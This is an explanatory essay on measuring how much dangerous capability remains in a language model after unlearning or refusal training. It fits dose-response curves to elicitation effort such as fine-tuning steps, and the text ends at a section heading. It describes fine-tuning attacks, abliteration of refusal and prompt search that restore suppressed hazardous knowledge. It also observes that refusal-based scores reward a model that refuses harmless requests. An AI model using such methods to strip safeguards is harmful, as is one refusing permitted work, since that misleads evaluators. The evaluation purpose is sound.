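# Measuring residual capability as a curve of elicitation effort

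## What does it mean to say that a capability has been removed?

AI developers sometimes say that they have removed a dangerous capability from a model, such as expert knowledge about pathogens. This is hard to check because a model that fails a test when simply asked the questions may pass after someone works on it for an hour. Researchers call this work elicitation, which covers any attempt to make a model show what it can do, whether by prompts, worked examples, extra computing at run time or further training. A model's residual capability is what people can still get it to do after the supposed removal. This depends on the elicitation effort, meaning the resources used, so a claim of removal is incomplete unless it states the effort.

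### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A language model consists of a fixed arrangement of calculations and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine their results. Given some text, the model computes which token, or fragment of text, is likely to come next. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a developer starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them until the predictions fit a huge collection of documents. Each adjustment, called a step, uses a small batch of examples. The same weights end up holding both facts about viruses and English grammar, so biology isn't stored in a separate file that a developer could delete.

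Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. If W is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the corrected table is W + BA, where B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. That leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, so training needs far fewer computing resources. A fine-tuning attack is fine-tuning done to undo a safeguard or restore a capability.

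Who can mount such an attack depends on how the model is released. Users of a closed model reach it through the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an excessively sycophantic update of GPT-4o. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast the GPT-4o case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that has over 3 million downloads a month and that nobody can recall. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make this laborious. If that is right, saying that a capability has been "removed" can only mean that restoring it takes a lot of effort.

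In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI argue that ordinary tests of a model's answers give only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. They conclude that assessors of an open-weight model should look at what a well-resourced user could extract from it by fine-tuning.

### Willingness and ability

A model may fail a question because it lacks the knowledge or because its training has taught it to decline. Researchers call the first a lack of ability and the second a lack of willingness, though "willingness" need not imply that the model wants anything.

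In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) borrow the distinction between competence and performance. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he keeps that skill even though he may get them wrong in a badly lit room. They propose that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "reliably" rules out luck, since a program that prints random tokens will occasionally print a right answer.

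*Willing but Unable* (2026) distinguishes refusal from inability in models that write code. The experimenters edited refusal out of the models (a technique called abliteration) and measured how often the models put security flaws into code on request. The edit made no detectable difference to a model with 3 billion parameters, whose rate on one test set was 31.7% before and 25.0% after, a gap within the noise. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 90% after the edit, because it already had the ability that the smaller model lacked.

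*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formally defines a capability as present if the average score E[m(M; q, p)] over many questions q and prompts p is significantly above a baseline τ and stays there when the wording changes slightly. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it.

Fine-tuning can fall on either side of that line, because it can uncover an old skill or teach a new one. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights, so a fine-tuned copy is strictly a different model. This convention is workable for philosophers but little help to a developer about to publish weights, who has to care what fine-tuned copies can do.

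### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

Developers have three main ways to limit a capability, and they act on different things.

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. The change inside the model can be small. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues, who traced refusal to a low-dimensional pattern in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Deleting the pattern kept the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse. The hazardous knowledge stays in the weights throughout, so this is suppression, in which the model stops showing a capability but keeps the knowledge behind it.

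Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, distinguish exact unlearning, which means retraining from scratch without the unwanted data, from approximate unlearning, which alters the trained model's weights. Exact unlearning is too expensive for large models, so in practice "unlearning" means the approximate kind, which has no formal guarantees.

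A method from the first version of a much-used paper, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, shows how it works. They fine-tune the model to make this quantity small:

‖M_new(x_f) − (M_old(x_f) + c·h)‖² + α·‖M_new(x_r) − M_old(x_r)‖²

M stands for the activations at one layer, before and after the change. On hazardous text x_f, the first term pushes the activations along a direction h, and the constant c sets how far. The direction h is the activations for "You are a novice at" some topic minus those for "You are an expert at" the same topic. On harmless text x_r, the second term keeps the activations where they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

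Unlearning may remove knowledge from a model's weights or only stop the model from expressing it. Goel and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and found that the probes could still identify texts from the set the model should have forgotten. This held for every major algorithm they tried, and they call the result shallow unlearning. Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method and then trained probes to pick out the right answers to hazardous questions, which did only slightly better than chance. The findings are compatible, since recognising a text as familiar is easier than recalling what it said. But a failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, and Li and colleagues concede that their method does not stop an open-weight model from relearning the material. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning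 have consistently been enough to undo leading methods of both refusal training and unlearning.

Data filtering keeps a model from learning hazardous material by leaving it out of the training documents, rather than by altering the weights afterwards. The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) flags documents that contain suspicious terms, and a small classifier can then decide which of the flagged ones to drop. Dropping all of them removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The attraction of filtering, as Concordia AI and Z.AI put it, is that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. The user can still try to teach it, though, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models make good use of hazardous information when someone supplies it in the prompt. Filtering also can't be applied to a model that has already been trained.

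### The usual measures

Most of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average. This is the test's floor, the score expected from a model without the capability. On the biology questions, a guesser will score within about 2.4 points of that average in 95% of runs.

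Li and colleagues score the test by checking which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. The model cannot refuse under this procedure, so refusal training alone may barely change the score.

A model could score well above the 25% floor without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they also use a reduced set of 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. Researchers usually run unlearning on a collection of texts that comes with the benchmark, but *SHRED* (2026) reports that only 46.1% of the correct cybersecurity answers share even one longer keyword with that collection, compared with 92.9% in biology. A method could therefore erase everything in the cybersecurity texts and still leave many of the questions answerable.

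A low WMDP score can also mean that the developer has damaged the model in general, since a broken model would look safe on WMDP too. Researchers therefore also run a test of general ability, most often MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to computer science. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), two of the unlearning methods brought WMDP scores close to the level of guessing but also lowered MMLU scores substantially.

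The common measure of refusal is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target items, on which an attack obtains the forbidden output. Another language model often judges the answers. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), the judge is told to count an answer as compliance if it includes harmful details, even partial ones, and as refusal if it offers safety warnings without them. Such a verdict doesn't show whether the details are correct. *Willing but Unable* similarly argues that combining refusals and failed attempts in a single rate confuses willingness with ability.

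### Two models with the same score

Suppose that a developer tests two models on WMDP. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score when simply asked | 26% | 26% |
| Score after 20 steps of fine-tuning | 60% | 26% |
| Steps needed to reach 50% | 20 or fewer | more than 20 |

The two models are indistinguishable on the ordinary test, where both appear to be guessing. But someone with the weights can get a good deal of hazardous knowledge out of Model A in a few minutes. Model A's developer may have only suppressed the knowledge, while Model B may never have learned it. The table does not prove this, because Model B might also have the knowledge but need 30 steps of fine-tuning, or a different kind of fine-tuning, to reveal it.

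Real scores of 26% are just as hard to interpret. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects the activations of Zephyr-7B while it runs. The model's score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score barely moved, from 58.90% to 58.05%. This is close to an ideal result by the usual standard, even though the method changes no weights, so anyone who has them can recover the original score with no effort by running the model without the redirection.

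One kind of safety claim gives a model's score at a fixed elicitation effort, such as "Model A scores 26% when simply asked", where the effort is zero, or "Model A scores 60% after 20 steps". Most published unlearning results give the score at zero effort. For instance, Li and colleagues report that their method cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%.

A claim can instead fix the result and give the effort needed to reach it. Li and colleagues did something close to this when they ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer from the original and unlearned versions of a larger model, Yi-34B. The search succeeded on the original in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The second result is censored, meaning that the search might succeed after more than 2,500 steps or might never succeed. The evidence is thin,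 since the trial used only one question from each of two fields. The choice of unit also matters, because there is no known rate for converting steps of prompt search into steps of fine-tuning.

The score at a fixed level of effort and the effort needed to reach a fixed score are both threshold claims, since each gives only one point on a curve. The alternative is to report the whole response curve, which is the measured capability at every level of effort up to some limit. O'Brien and colleagues measured this curve for their filtered models through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, averaging the scores over two full fine-tuning runs and two low-rank ones.

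A reader could see from a curve whether Model A levels off at 60% or keeps climbing, and whether Model B's resistance fails at step 30. But measuring a curve takes more time and computing power. The fine-tuning attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and a curve covers only the kind of attack used to produce it. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs a yes or a no, which is easier to get by comparing a single number with an agreed limit. When a developer says a capability is gone, should it report the score at a stated effort, the effort needed to reach a stated score, or the whole curve?

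## What does a response curve look like, and how is one fitted?

Pharmacologists use a dose-response curve to describe how a drug's effect depends on the dose. The same mathematics works for AI models, with elicitation effort in place of the dose and the test score in place of the effect.

### From tolerances to a curve

Suppose a developer has tried to remove a model's knowledge of biology, and someone then fine-tunes the model to bring it back. Each test question has a tolerance, defined here as the number of training steps after which the model starts to answer it correctly. One question might have a tolerance of 10 steps and another 900. After x steps, the model has recovered every question with a tolerance of x or less. The share of recovered questions, F(x), is the cumulative distribution of the tolerances, and it climbs fastest where many questions have similar tolerances.

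Tolerances can differ by factors of a hundred or more, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. If these follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, then F(x) = 1 / (1 + (ED50/x)^h). The test score differs from F(x), because the model will guess some answers correctly and because it never knew others in the first place. Allowing for both gives the log-logistic curve:

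p(x) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + (ED50/x)^h)

Here p(x) is the expected score after x steps. It has four parameters:

- The floor is the score before any recovery, here the 25% from guessing.
- The ceiling is the score that the curve approaches as effort grows. With a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 65% means that about 53% of the questions are recoverable and the model guesses at the rest.
- The half-recovery effort, or ED50 (for "effective dose"), is the number of steps at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling. Half of the recoverable questions have a tolerance below this.
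- The slope h describes how similar the tolerances are. If h is large, most questions yield at about the same effort and the curve is steep.

*Dose-Response Analysis Using R* (Ritz, Baty and colleagues, 2015) describes log-logistic models as by far the most used dose-response models. The alternatives it lists correspond to other distributions of tolerance. A log-normal distribution gives a curve very similar to the log-logistic one, while a Weibull distribution gives an asymmetric curve.

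Treating tolerance as fixed is a simplification, because a model may answer a question correctly at step 100 and wrongly at step 150. An average score can also be the same whether a model has fully recovered half of the questions or half-recovered its grasp of all of them. An experimenter can check which is the case by keeping the results for each question over several training runs.

### Two models with the same half-recovery effort

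Two invented models, C and D, differ only in slope. Both have a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 65% and a half-recovery effort of 100 steps.

| Fine-tuning steps | Score of Model C (h = 1) | Score of Model D (h = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| 50 | 38.3% | 27.4% |
| 100 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 200 | 51.7% | 62.6% |
| 1,000 | 61.4% | 65.0% |

Solving the equation for x gives the effort needed to regain a fraction f of the recoverable range:

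x = ED50 · (f / (1 − f))^(1/h)

For f = 0.05, this is 100/19, or about 5 steps, for Model C. For Model D it is 100 divided by the fourth root of 19, or about 48 steps. The order reverses at the top of the curve, where regaining 95% takes 1,900 steps for C and 209 for D. Model D is therefore safer against an attacker who can run 10 steps, and C is safer against one who can run 200. A claim that gave only the ED50 would not show this difference, because both models have the same ED50.

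Pharmacologists compare two drugs by their relative potency, the ratio of the doses that produce the same effect. Ritz and colleagues point out that this ratio is constant only in special cases and more often changes with the level of effect. For C and D, the ratio of D's effort to C's falls from about 9 at 5% recovery to 1 at 50% and about 0.1 at 95%. A claim that a safeguard makes an attack take nine times as much effort is therefore incomplete without the level of recovery.

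It also matters whether "half" refers to the curve's own range or to a fixed score. *A design approach for bitopic kinase inhibitors* (2026), a pharmacology paper, uses EC50 for the concentration at the midpoint of the fitted curve and IC50 for the concentration at which the curve crosses 50% of the untreated response. Imagine a model whose score can only rise from 25% to 35%. Its ED50 might be 10 steps, which sounds alarming, but the model would never reach 50%. Models C and D reach that score after about 167 and 114 steps. For safety, the effort needed to reach a fixed score is usually more informative than the ED50, although the ED50 is useful for describing the curve.

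A cautious developer would want to set a limit at the low end of the curve (toxicologists use such low-effect levels, called benchmark doses), but that end is the hardest to measure. For both models, 5% of the recoverable range is two percentage points, less than the chance variation in a guesser's score on the WMDP biology questions. A fitted curve can provide an estimate, but the estimate depends on the assumed distribution. Model C regains 1% of its range after about 1 step. A log-normal curve with the same ED50 and the same steepness at that point would put this at 2.4 steps, though the two curves would be hard to tell apart near the middle.

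### The psychometric function

Researchers who study the senses use the same curve. In a typical experiment, an observer has to say which of two displays contained a faint pattern, and the experimenter varies the contrast. Wichmann and Hill (2001) write the probability of a correct answer at intensity x as the psychometric function:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

The guessing rate γ is the probability of being right without seeing anything. The lapse rate λ covers errors unrelated to the intensity, such as those made after blinking. If γ is the floor, 1 − λ is the ceiling, and F has the log-logistic form, this formula becomes the equation for p(x). *Fitting the psychometric function* (Treutwein and Strasburger, 1999) notes that researchers usually set γ to 1/*a* when there are *a* options to choose from.

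Researchers often also set λ to zero, assuming that an observer will always see a strong enough pattern. Wichmann and Hill show that this can badly distort the fit. Their hypothetical observer completes six blocks of up to 50 trials, with a perfect score in the block of highest intensity, and the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045 at its midpoint. (This slope is the rise in F per unit of intensity, not h.) The observer then blinks on the last trial and guesses wrongly, which lowers the score in that block from 100% to 98%. With λ fixed at zero, this one error in about 300 trials nearly halves the slope, to 0.560. With λ free to vary, the slope is 1.062.

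This happens because the first curve predicts almost 100% at the highest intensity, so even one error there would be very improbable. The fitting procedure can't lower the ceiling, so it flattens the whole curve. The same mistake in an elicitation study would distort the estimates that matter most for safety. If a wrong ceiling lowered the fitted h from 4 to 2 but left the ED50 at 100 steps, the estimated effort for 5% recovery would fall from 48 steps to 23.

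Wichmann and Hill restrict λ to between 0 and 0.06, because a competent observer rarely lapses more often than that. This limit would be too low for most language models. Zephyr-7B originally scored 65.5% on the WMDP biology questions, so λ is about 0.345 if fine-tuning only restores that accuracy. In this case, λ mostly represents questions that the model could never answer correctly.

Letting λ vary can still leave the estimates biased. Prins tried to replicate Wichmann and Hill's finding that it makes them essentially unbiased, but in 2012 reported systematic biases in both threshold and slope, especially when an adaptive method had chosen the intensities. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, the problem arises when there are few or no trials near the top of the curve. The data then contain almost no information about λ.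 An elicitation study should therefore use some of its budget to train far past the point where the score seems to level off.

### Choosing which levels to test

The simplest way to measure a psychometric function is the method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter picks the intensities in advance and runs many trials at each. This wastes trials at intensities where the outcome is nearly certain. Adaptive methods use the answers so far to choose the next intensity.

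The best known is QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983. It assigns a probability to each possible value of the threshold and updates these probabilities after every answer. King-Smith et al. (1994) describe QUEST's family of methods as running each trial at the currently most likely threshold and taking the most likely value after the last trial as the final estimate. This is efficient for finding one point, but Kuss et al. (2005) advise against using such trials to estimate the whole curve, because the trials cluster around that point.

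The psi method, from 1999, estimates the threshold and the slope together. Before each trial, the software calculates how much a right or a wrong answer at each available intensity would narrow down the plausible curves. It weights the two outcomes by their probabilities and picks the intensity with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. A later version, psi-marginal, concentrates on the parameters of interest and averages over the others.

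*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on simulated observers with 60 to 120 trials each. When performance only rose with intensity, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli at 120 trials. But some real curves rise and then fall. In depth perception, for example, an observer can fail because the difference between the two eyes' images is too large or too small. When the simulated curves rose and then fell but the fitting procedure assumed they could only rise, every method had a median error above 4,000%. Allowing for a fall in the fitting procedure brought the median error below 5%.

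Chopin and colleagues also simulated observers who guessed on every trial, and counted how often each method reported a threshold for them. A model that has really lost a skill resembles these observers, and any ED50 fitted to its answers would be spurious. When the procedure allowed for falling curves, the method of constant stimuli reported a threshold for 56% to 62% of the guessers. Psi-marginal did so for about 4% at 60 trials and 0.15% at 120. This seems a good reason for elicitation researchers to test whether their whole procedure produces a recovery curve for a model that cannot have the skill.

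In fine-tuning, the adaptive choice can come after training, because a run of 10,000 steps passes through every smaller number of steps. The experimenter can save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, and decide later which to score. If the model scores 26% at step 100 and 60% at step 1,000, scoring the checkpoint at step 300 takes only one more run of the test. However, many training recipes gradually shrink the adjustments to the weights over the planned length of the run, so step 300 of a long run may not match the end of a 300-step attack. Adaptive methods should save the most when each level of effort needs its own run, for instance when effort means the number of training examples.

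### Fitting a curve to training runs

Suppose that the model answers k of n questions correctly at a checkpoint. A candidate curve predicts a probability p(x) of a correct answer there, and the log-likelihood measures how well the prediction fits:

k · log p(x) + (n − k) · log(1 − p(x))

The software adds this up over the checkpoints and searches for the parameters that maximize the total. For instance, if a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly at step 50, Model C's curve, which predicts 38.3%, makes this result about 39 times as probable as Model D's, which predicts 27.4%. The fit should also include the score at zero effort. The equation divides by x, but p(x) approaches the floor as x approaches zero, so Ritz and colleagues' software uses the floor as the predicted value there.

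A fitted ED50 needs a confidence interval. By default, Ritz and colleagues' software uses the delta method, which approximates the uncertainty from how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of the best fit. For very small data sets, they suggest fitting the logarithm of the ED50, whose errors are more likely to be symmetric. A companion paper by Wichmann and Hill (2001) uses the bootstrap instead. The analyst simulates, say, 1,000 new data sets from the fitted curve, fits each one in the same way, and takes the range of the middle 950 ED50 values as the interval.

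Both approaches will give intervals that are too narrow if the analyst treats every checkpoint as a separate experiment. Ritz and colleagues state that their framework assumes independent responses, but checkpoints from one training run are not independent. They share the same random seed (which sets the order of the training examples, among other things) and usually the same test questions. If a run starts well by chance, all of its early checkpoints will score high. Scoring 50 checkpoints instead of 10 gives a more detailed curve for that run, but no information about how a second run would go.

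A simple remedy is to resample whole runs in the bootstrap, and to resample questions while keeping each question's results at every checkpoint together. This only works with enough runs. A standard 95% interval for the average log ED50 extends 2.8 standard errors in each direction with five runs, but 12.7 with two, which is usually too wide to be useful. O'Brien and colleagues averaged four runs of two kinds, which shows the general course of recovery but gives little information about how much runs of the same kind vary.

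Another remedy is to model the dependence. Kutomanov (2026) does this in *Instruction Capacity*, which borrows the effective dose directly from Ritz and colleagues. Kutomanov measures how many instructions GPT-4o mini can follow at once. Each instruction is a rule to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program can check every replacement. The dose is the number of rules, and here the response falls as the dose rises. The data cover 2,958 requests and 642,430 replacements. Because replacements in the same request share its difficulty, Kutomanov gives each request a random shift, up or down, in the log-odds of a correct replacement.

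Requests vary so much that accuracy on one of median difficulty has to reach 99.3% for the average over all requests to reach 95%. Allowing for this, GPT-4o mini can hold 36.6 ± 5.4 rules at 95% accuracy and 43.9 ± 6.6 rules at 50% accuracy. A log-logistic curve through those two estimates would have a slope of about 16, far steeper than Model D's, but that figure is very uncertain. These numbers apply to the easiest conditions, at the start of the answer to a short text in which few words need replacing.

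### Runs that never recover

Analysts can also describe each run by its recovery time, such as the first step at which the score reaches 50%. Each run, rather than each question, then has a tolerance. Ritz and colleagues include such event times among the responses that dose-response curves can summarise, and they note that their models are closely linked to those of survival analysis, the statistics of times until death or failure.

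Survival analysis has a standard treatment for censored results. Let G(t) be the probability that a run has recovered by step t. If the experimenter scores the model every 100 steps and it first passes 50% at step 300, the run recovered between steps 200 and 300 and contributes G(300) − G(200) to the likelihood. A run that has not recovered by step 10,000 contributes 1 − G(10,000), the probability that recovery takes more than 10,000 steps.

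Suppose three of five runs recover, at steps 400, 700 and 1,200, and the other two have not recovered when training stops at step 10,000. The median recovery time is 1,200 steps, since two runs were faster and two were slower. Leaving out the two unrecovered runs would lower the median to 700 and make the safeguard look weaker than it is. Entering 10,000 for them does not change the median here, but it gives an average of 4,460 steps, when the true average could be far higher.

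If all five runs fail to recover, the likelihood keeps growing as the ED50 increases, so the ED50 has no best estimate and can only be reported as a lower bound. Even that bound is weak, because five failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a 45% chance that the next run will recover within 10,000 steps.

When a limit lies beyond the tested range, Kutomanov similarly either reports the edge of that range as a lower bound or uses the fitted curve and marks the result as an extrapolation. For example, Kutomanov estimates that GPT-4o mini's accuracy falls to 50% after 11,890 words of an answer, but the longest text tested had 10,240 words.

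Noise can also make the measured recovery time too early. If the true score stays just below 50%, one checkpoint will eventually score above 50% by chance. Requiring two consecutive checkpoints above 50% makes this error less likely, as does reading the crossing from a fitted curve.

### Curves that fall again

Scores can also fall as effort increases, since a long training run on a small collection of texts may damage the model. The log-logistic curve cannot change direction to describe this, but Ritz and colleagues offer models that can. Biologists use them for substances that are beneficial in small doses and harmful in large ones.

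Bhandari and Wade (2026) ran into this problem with language models in *Steering Under Compression*. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs, and the dose was the strength of the pattern. One pattern was meant to make four models reason at greater length. At lower strengths it worked smoothly, and the median answer from Qwen2.5-7B grew from 203 to 258 tokens. At higher strengths the answers approached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the models produced no usable answers, which Bhandari and Wade recorded as a length of zero.

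Bhandari and Wade had planned to compare the models at half of their maximum effect, defining the maximum as the value farthest from the starting length. For three of the four models, that value was zero, where the output had collapsed, so the point meant to mark half of the lengthening effect was an answer shorter than the original. In all 60 experiments, the rule selected a dose on the steep drop between the last strength that worked and the first that failed completely. They fixed the rule by excluding any strength at which more than 10% of answers failed and measuring the maximum over the rest.

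An attacker who sees the score drop during fine-tuning can go back to the best checkpoint, so a safety assessment should use the highest score reached within a given budget, which never falls as the budget grows. But the highest of many noisy scores is biased upwards. If a model guesses on all 1,273 WMDP biology questions, the best of 20 independent scores will on average be about 2.3 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the real bias is smaller. The experimenter can avoid it by choosing the checkpoint with half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

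### A ceiling that the data never reach

Many attacks stop while the score is still climbing, and then the data cannot determine the ceiling. When x is much smaller than the ED50, the curve is approximately

p(x) ≈ floor + (ceiling − floor) · (x/ED50)^h

After only a few steps, a model with a high ceiling and a large ED50 can look almost the same as one with a low ceiling and a small ED50. For example, suppose two models both have h = 1 and a floor of 25%, but one has a ceiling of 65% and an ED50 of 1,000 steps, while the other has a ceiling of 45% and an ED50 of 500 steps. After 50 steps they score 26.9% and 26.8%, a difference too small for any practical test to detect. After 5,000 steps they score 58% and 43%.

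An analyst can instead take the ceiling from another source, most naturally the score that the original model, with nothing removed, reaches after the same fine-tuning. This assumes that the attack can restore all of the removed capability. If the removal did permanent damage, the assumed ceiling will be too high and the fitted slope too low, much as in Wichmann and Hill's example. It is safer to fit the curve under several plausible ceilings and report only results that hold under all of them, such as the effort needed to reach a score that the model did reach.

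*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a ceiling for prompts. Its method collects short instructions that improve a model's performance, then estimates how many are still missing with a technique ecologists use to count species. Few are left to find if independent searches keep turning up the same instructions, but there are probably many more if most turn up only once. Suppose the searches find 40 instructions, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice. The estimated number still missing is (12 × 11) / (2 × 7), or about 9, which tends to be an underestimate. The method then fits a curve to the value of the instructions found so far and extends it to cover the missing ones.

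They report errors of about 5% when they predict the later progress of a search from its middle. But they assume without testing that the curve levels off, and the estimate covers only what their own search methods could eventually find. A developer who used the method on a suppressed capability would learn roughly how much more the same kind of attack could extract, but not what a different kind could do.

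### Checking that the test responds to the effort

A flat curve can mean that the capability is gone, or that the test is insensitive to the kind of effort involved. Bhandari and Wade planned to use MMLU to check whether steering harmed their models' general ability, and the scores stayed flat as steering strength increased. But they were applying the steering pattern only at the last token, and MMLU needs only a single prediction, so the pattern acted once and had little chance to do harm. When they applied it at every token, the MMLU score fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They called their original set-up "dose-blind" and switched to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require the model to write out a solution.

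The usual way of scoring WMDP has the same weakness, since it takes a single prediction and leaves no room for reasoning. Someone who measured elicitation effort as the length of reasoning would find a flat curve, whatever the model's capability. To guard against this, the experimenter can run a positive control, which applies the same effort to a model known to have the capability in a suppressed form and checks that its score rises. Ritz and colleagues' software also includes a test that compares the fitted curve with a horizontal line, but it cannot show why the score did not change.

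### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Elicitation effort has several dimensions, unlike a drug dose, which is a single number. Fine-tuning attacks differ in the number of steps, the number and quality of the examples, the size of each adjustment and the skill of the person running them. The response is therefore a surface over all these variables, and a curve is one path across it. An ED50 of 100 steps holds only for the examples and settings the experimenter used.

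Kutomanov's results show how much the other dimensions can matter. With eight rules and a text of eight different words, all of which needed replacing, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right. With the same rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer. The number of rules it could follow at 95% accuracy fell from about 37 when few words needed replacing to about 19 when all of them did. Kutomanov ended up with five measures of load and found that the effects of two of them, text length and position in the answer, were not additive.

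The more serious difference is that an attacker optimises. In a drug trial, everyone receives the same substance, and the curve describes an average response to it. An attacker looks for whichever method works best within the budget, and can repeat an attack with different seeds and keep the best result. The relevant quantity is the highest score that any method can reach for an effort of x:

P(x) = max over attacks a of p_a(x)

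Suppose the two columns of scores for Models C and D came from two attacks on a single model. An attacker with 10 steps would choose the first attack and score 28.6%, and one with 200 steps would choose the second and score 62.6%. The combined curve is higher than each original curve over part of the range and is no longer log-logistic. Any curve that a developer measures is therefore a lower bound on P(x), even if its statistical interval is very narrow, because the interval covers only repetitions of the same attack.

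Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted an upper boundary of this kind directly, though for ordinary performance and not for attacks. They plotted benchmark scores for thousands of models, which various developers had fine-tuned in different ways, against the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining. Their curve has the same form as p(x), with a floor, a range and a slope. They fitted it so that 98% of models, rather than half, should fall below it. It described the data about as well as a more flexible curve and predicted slightly better where later models would fall.

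For four of the six benchmarks, the boundary barely moved from one period to the next. For difficult mathematics problems it kept rising, as developers found better ways to train models with the same amount of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their boundary as a summary of known methods, which a new method could exceed. A new attack could likewise exceed a boundary drawn over all known attacks. There are also at most dozens of published attacks on any one safeguard, too few to estimate a 98% level from.

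## Can a test tell a lost skill from a withheld one, and how little skill can it detect?

Psychologists also have to distinguish ability from willingness. Someone who rarely reports hearing a faint tone may have poor hearing, or may say "yes" only when certain. Detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, measures the two separately. Evaluators can use it too, because they have to decide from a noisy test score whether a model has any skill left.

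### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a hearing test mixes trials with a tone and trials without one. Each trial gives the listener some amount of evidence for a tone. Noise in the nervous system makes this amount vary, so a silent trial can produce more evidence than a faint tone. Signal detection theory describes the evidence with two overlapping bell curves, one for silence and another, further to the right, for tones. The listener says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

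Saying "yes" to a tone is a hit, and saying "yes" to silence is a false alarm. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, researchers calculate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The value c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the peaks, and is positive if the listener is reluctant to say "yes".

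*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example from memory for faces. Participant A recognises 84% of the faces from an earlier list and mistakes 16% of new faces for old ones. Participant B recognises 98% but mistakes 50% of the new ones. On average, A is right 84% of the time and B 74%, yet both have the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2.0. B is less accurate because B says "old" more readily, with a criterion c of −1 instead of 0.

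A change of criterion can look like a loss of ability. The table shows a listener who becomes much more cautious while d′ stays at 1.5.

| | c = 0 | c = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hits | 77% | 23% |
| False alarms | 23% | 1% |
| Correct in a two-alternative forced choice | 86% | 86% |

In a two-alternative forced choice, the listener hears two intervals and says which one contained the tone. Picking the interval with more evidence requires no criterion, so caution doesn't affect the score. The expected score is the share of a normal curve below d′/√2, which is 1.06 standard deviations here.

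Someone who looked only at the hits in this table might conclude that the listener was going deaf. Wixted calls testing only one kind of trial a surprisingly common mistake. The attack success rate has the same weakness, since a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect safety score.

Rates of 0% and 100% are a practical problem because they have no finite z. Wixted handles this by counting half an error, which turns 25 hits out of 25 into a rate of 98%. The estimated d′ for a model that refuses nearly everything will therefore depend heavily on the number of trials.

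### The dispute over sensory thresholds

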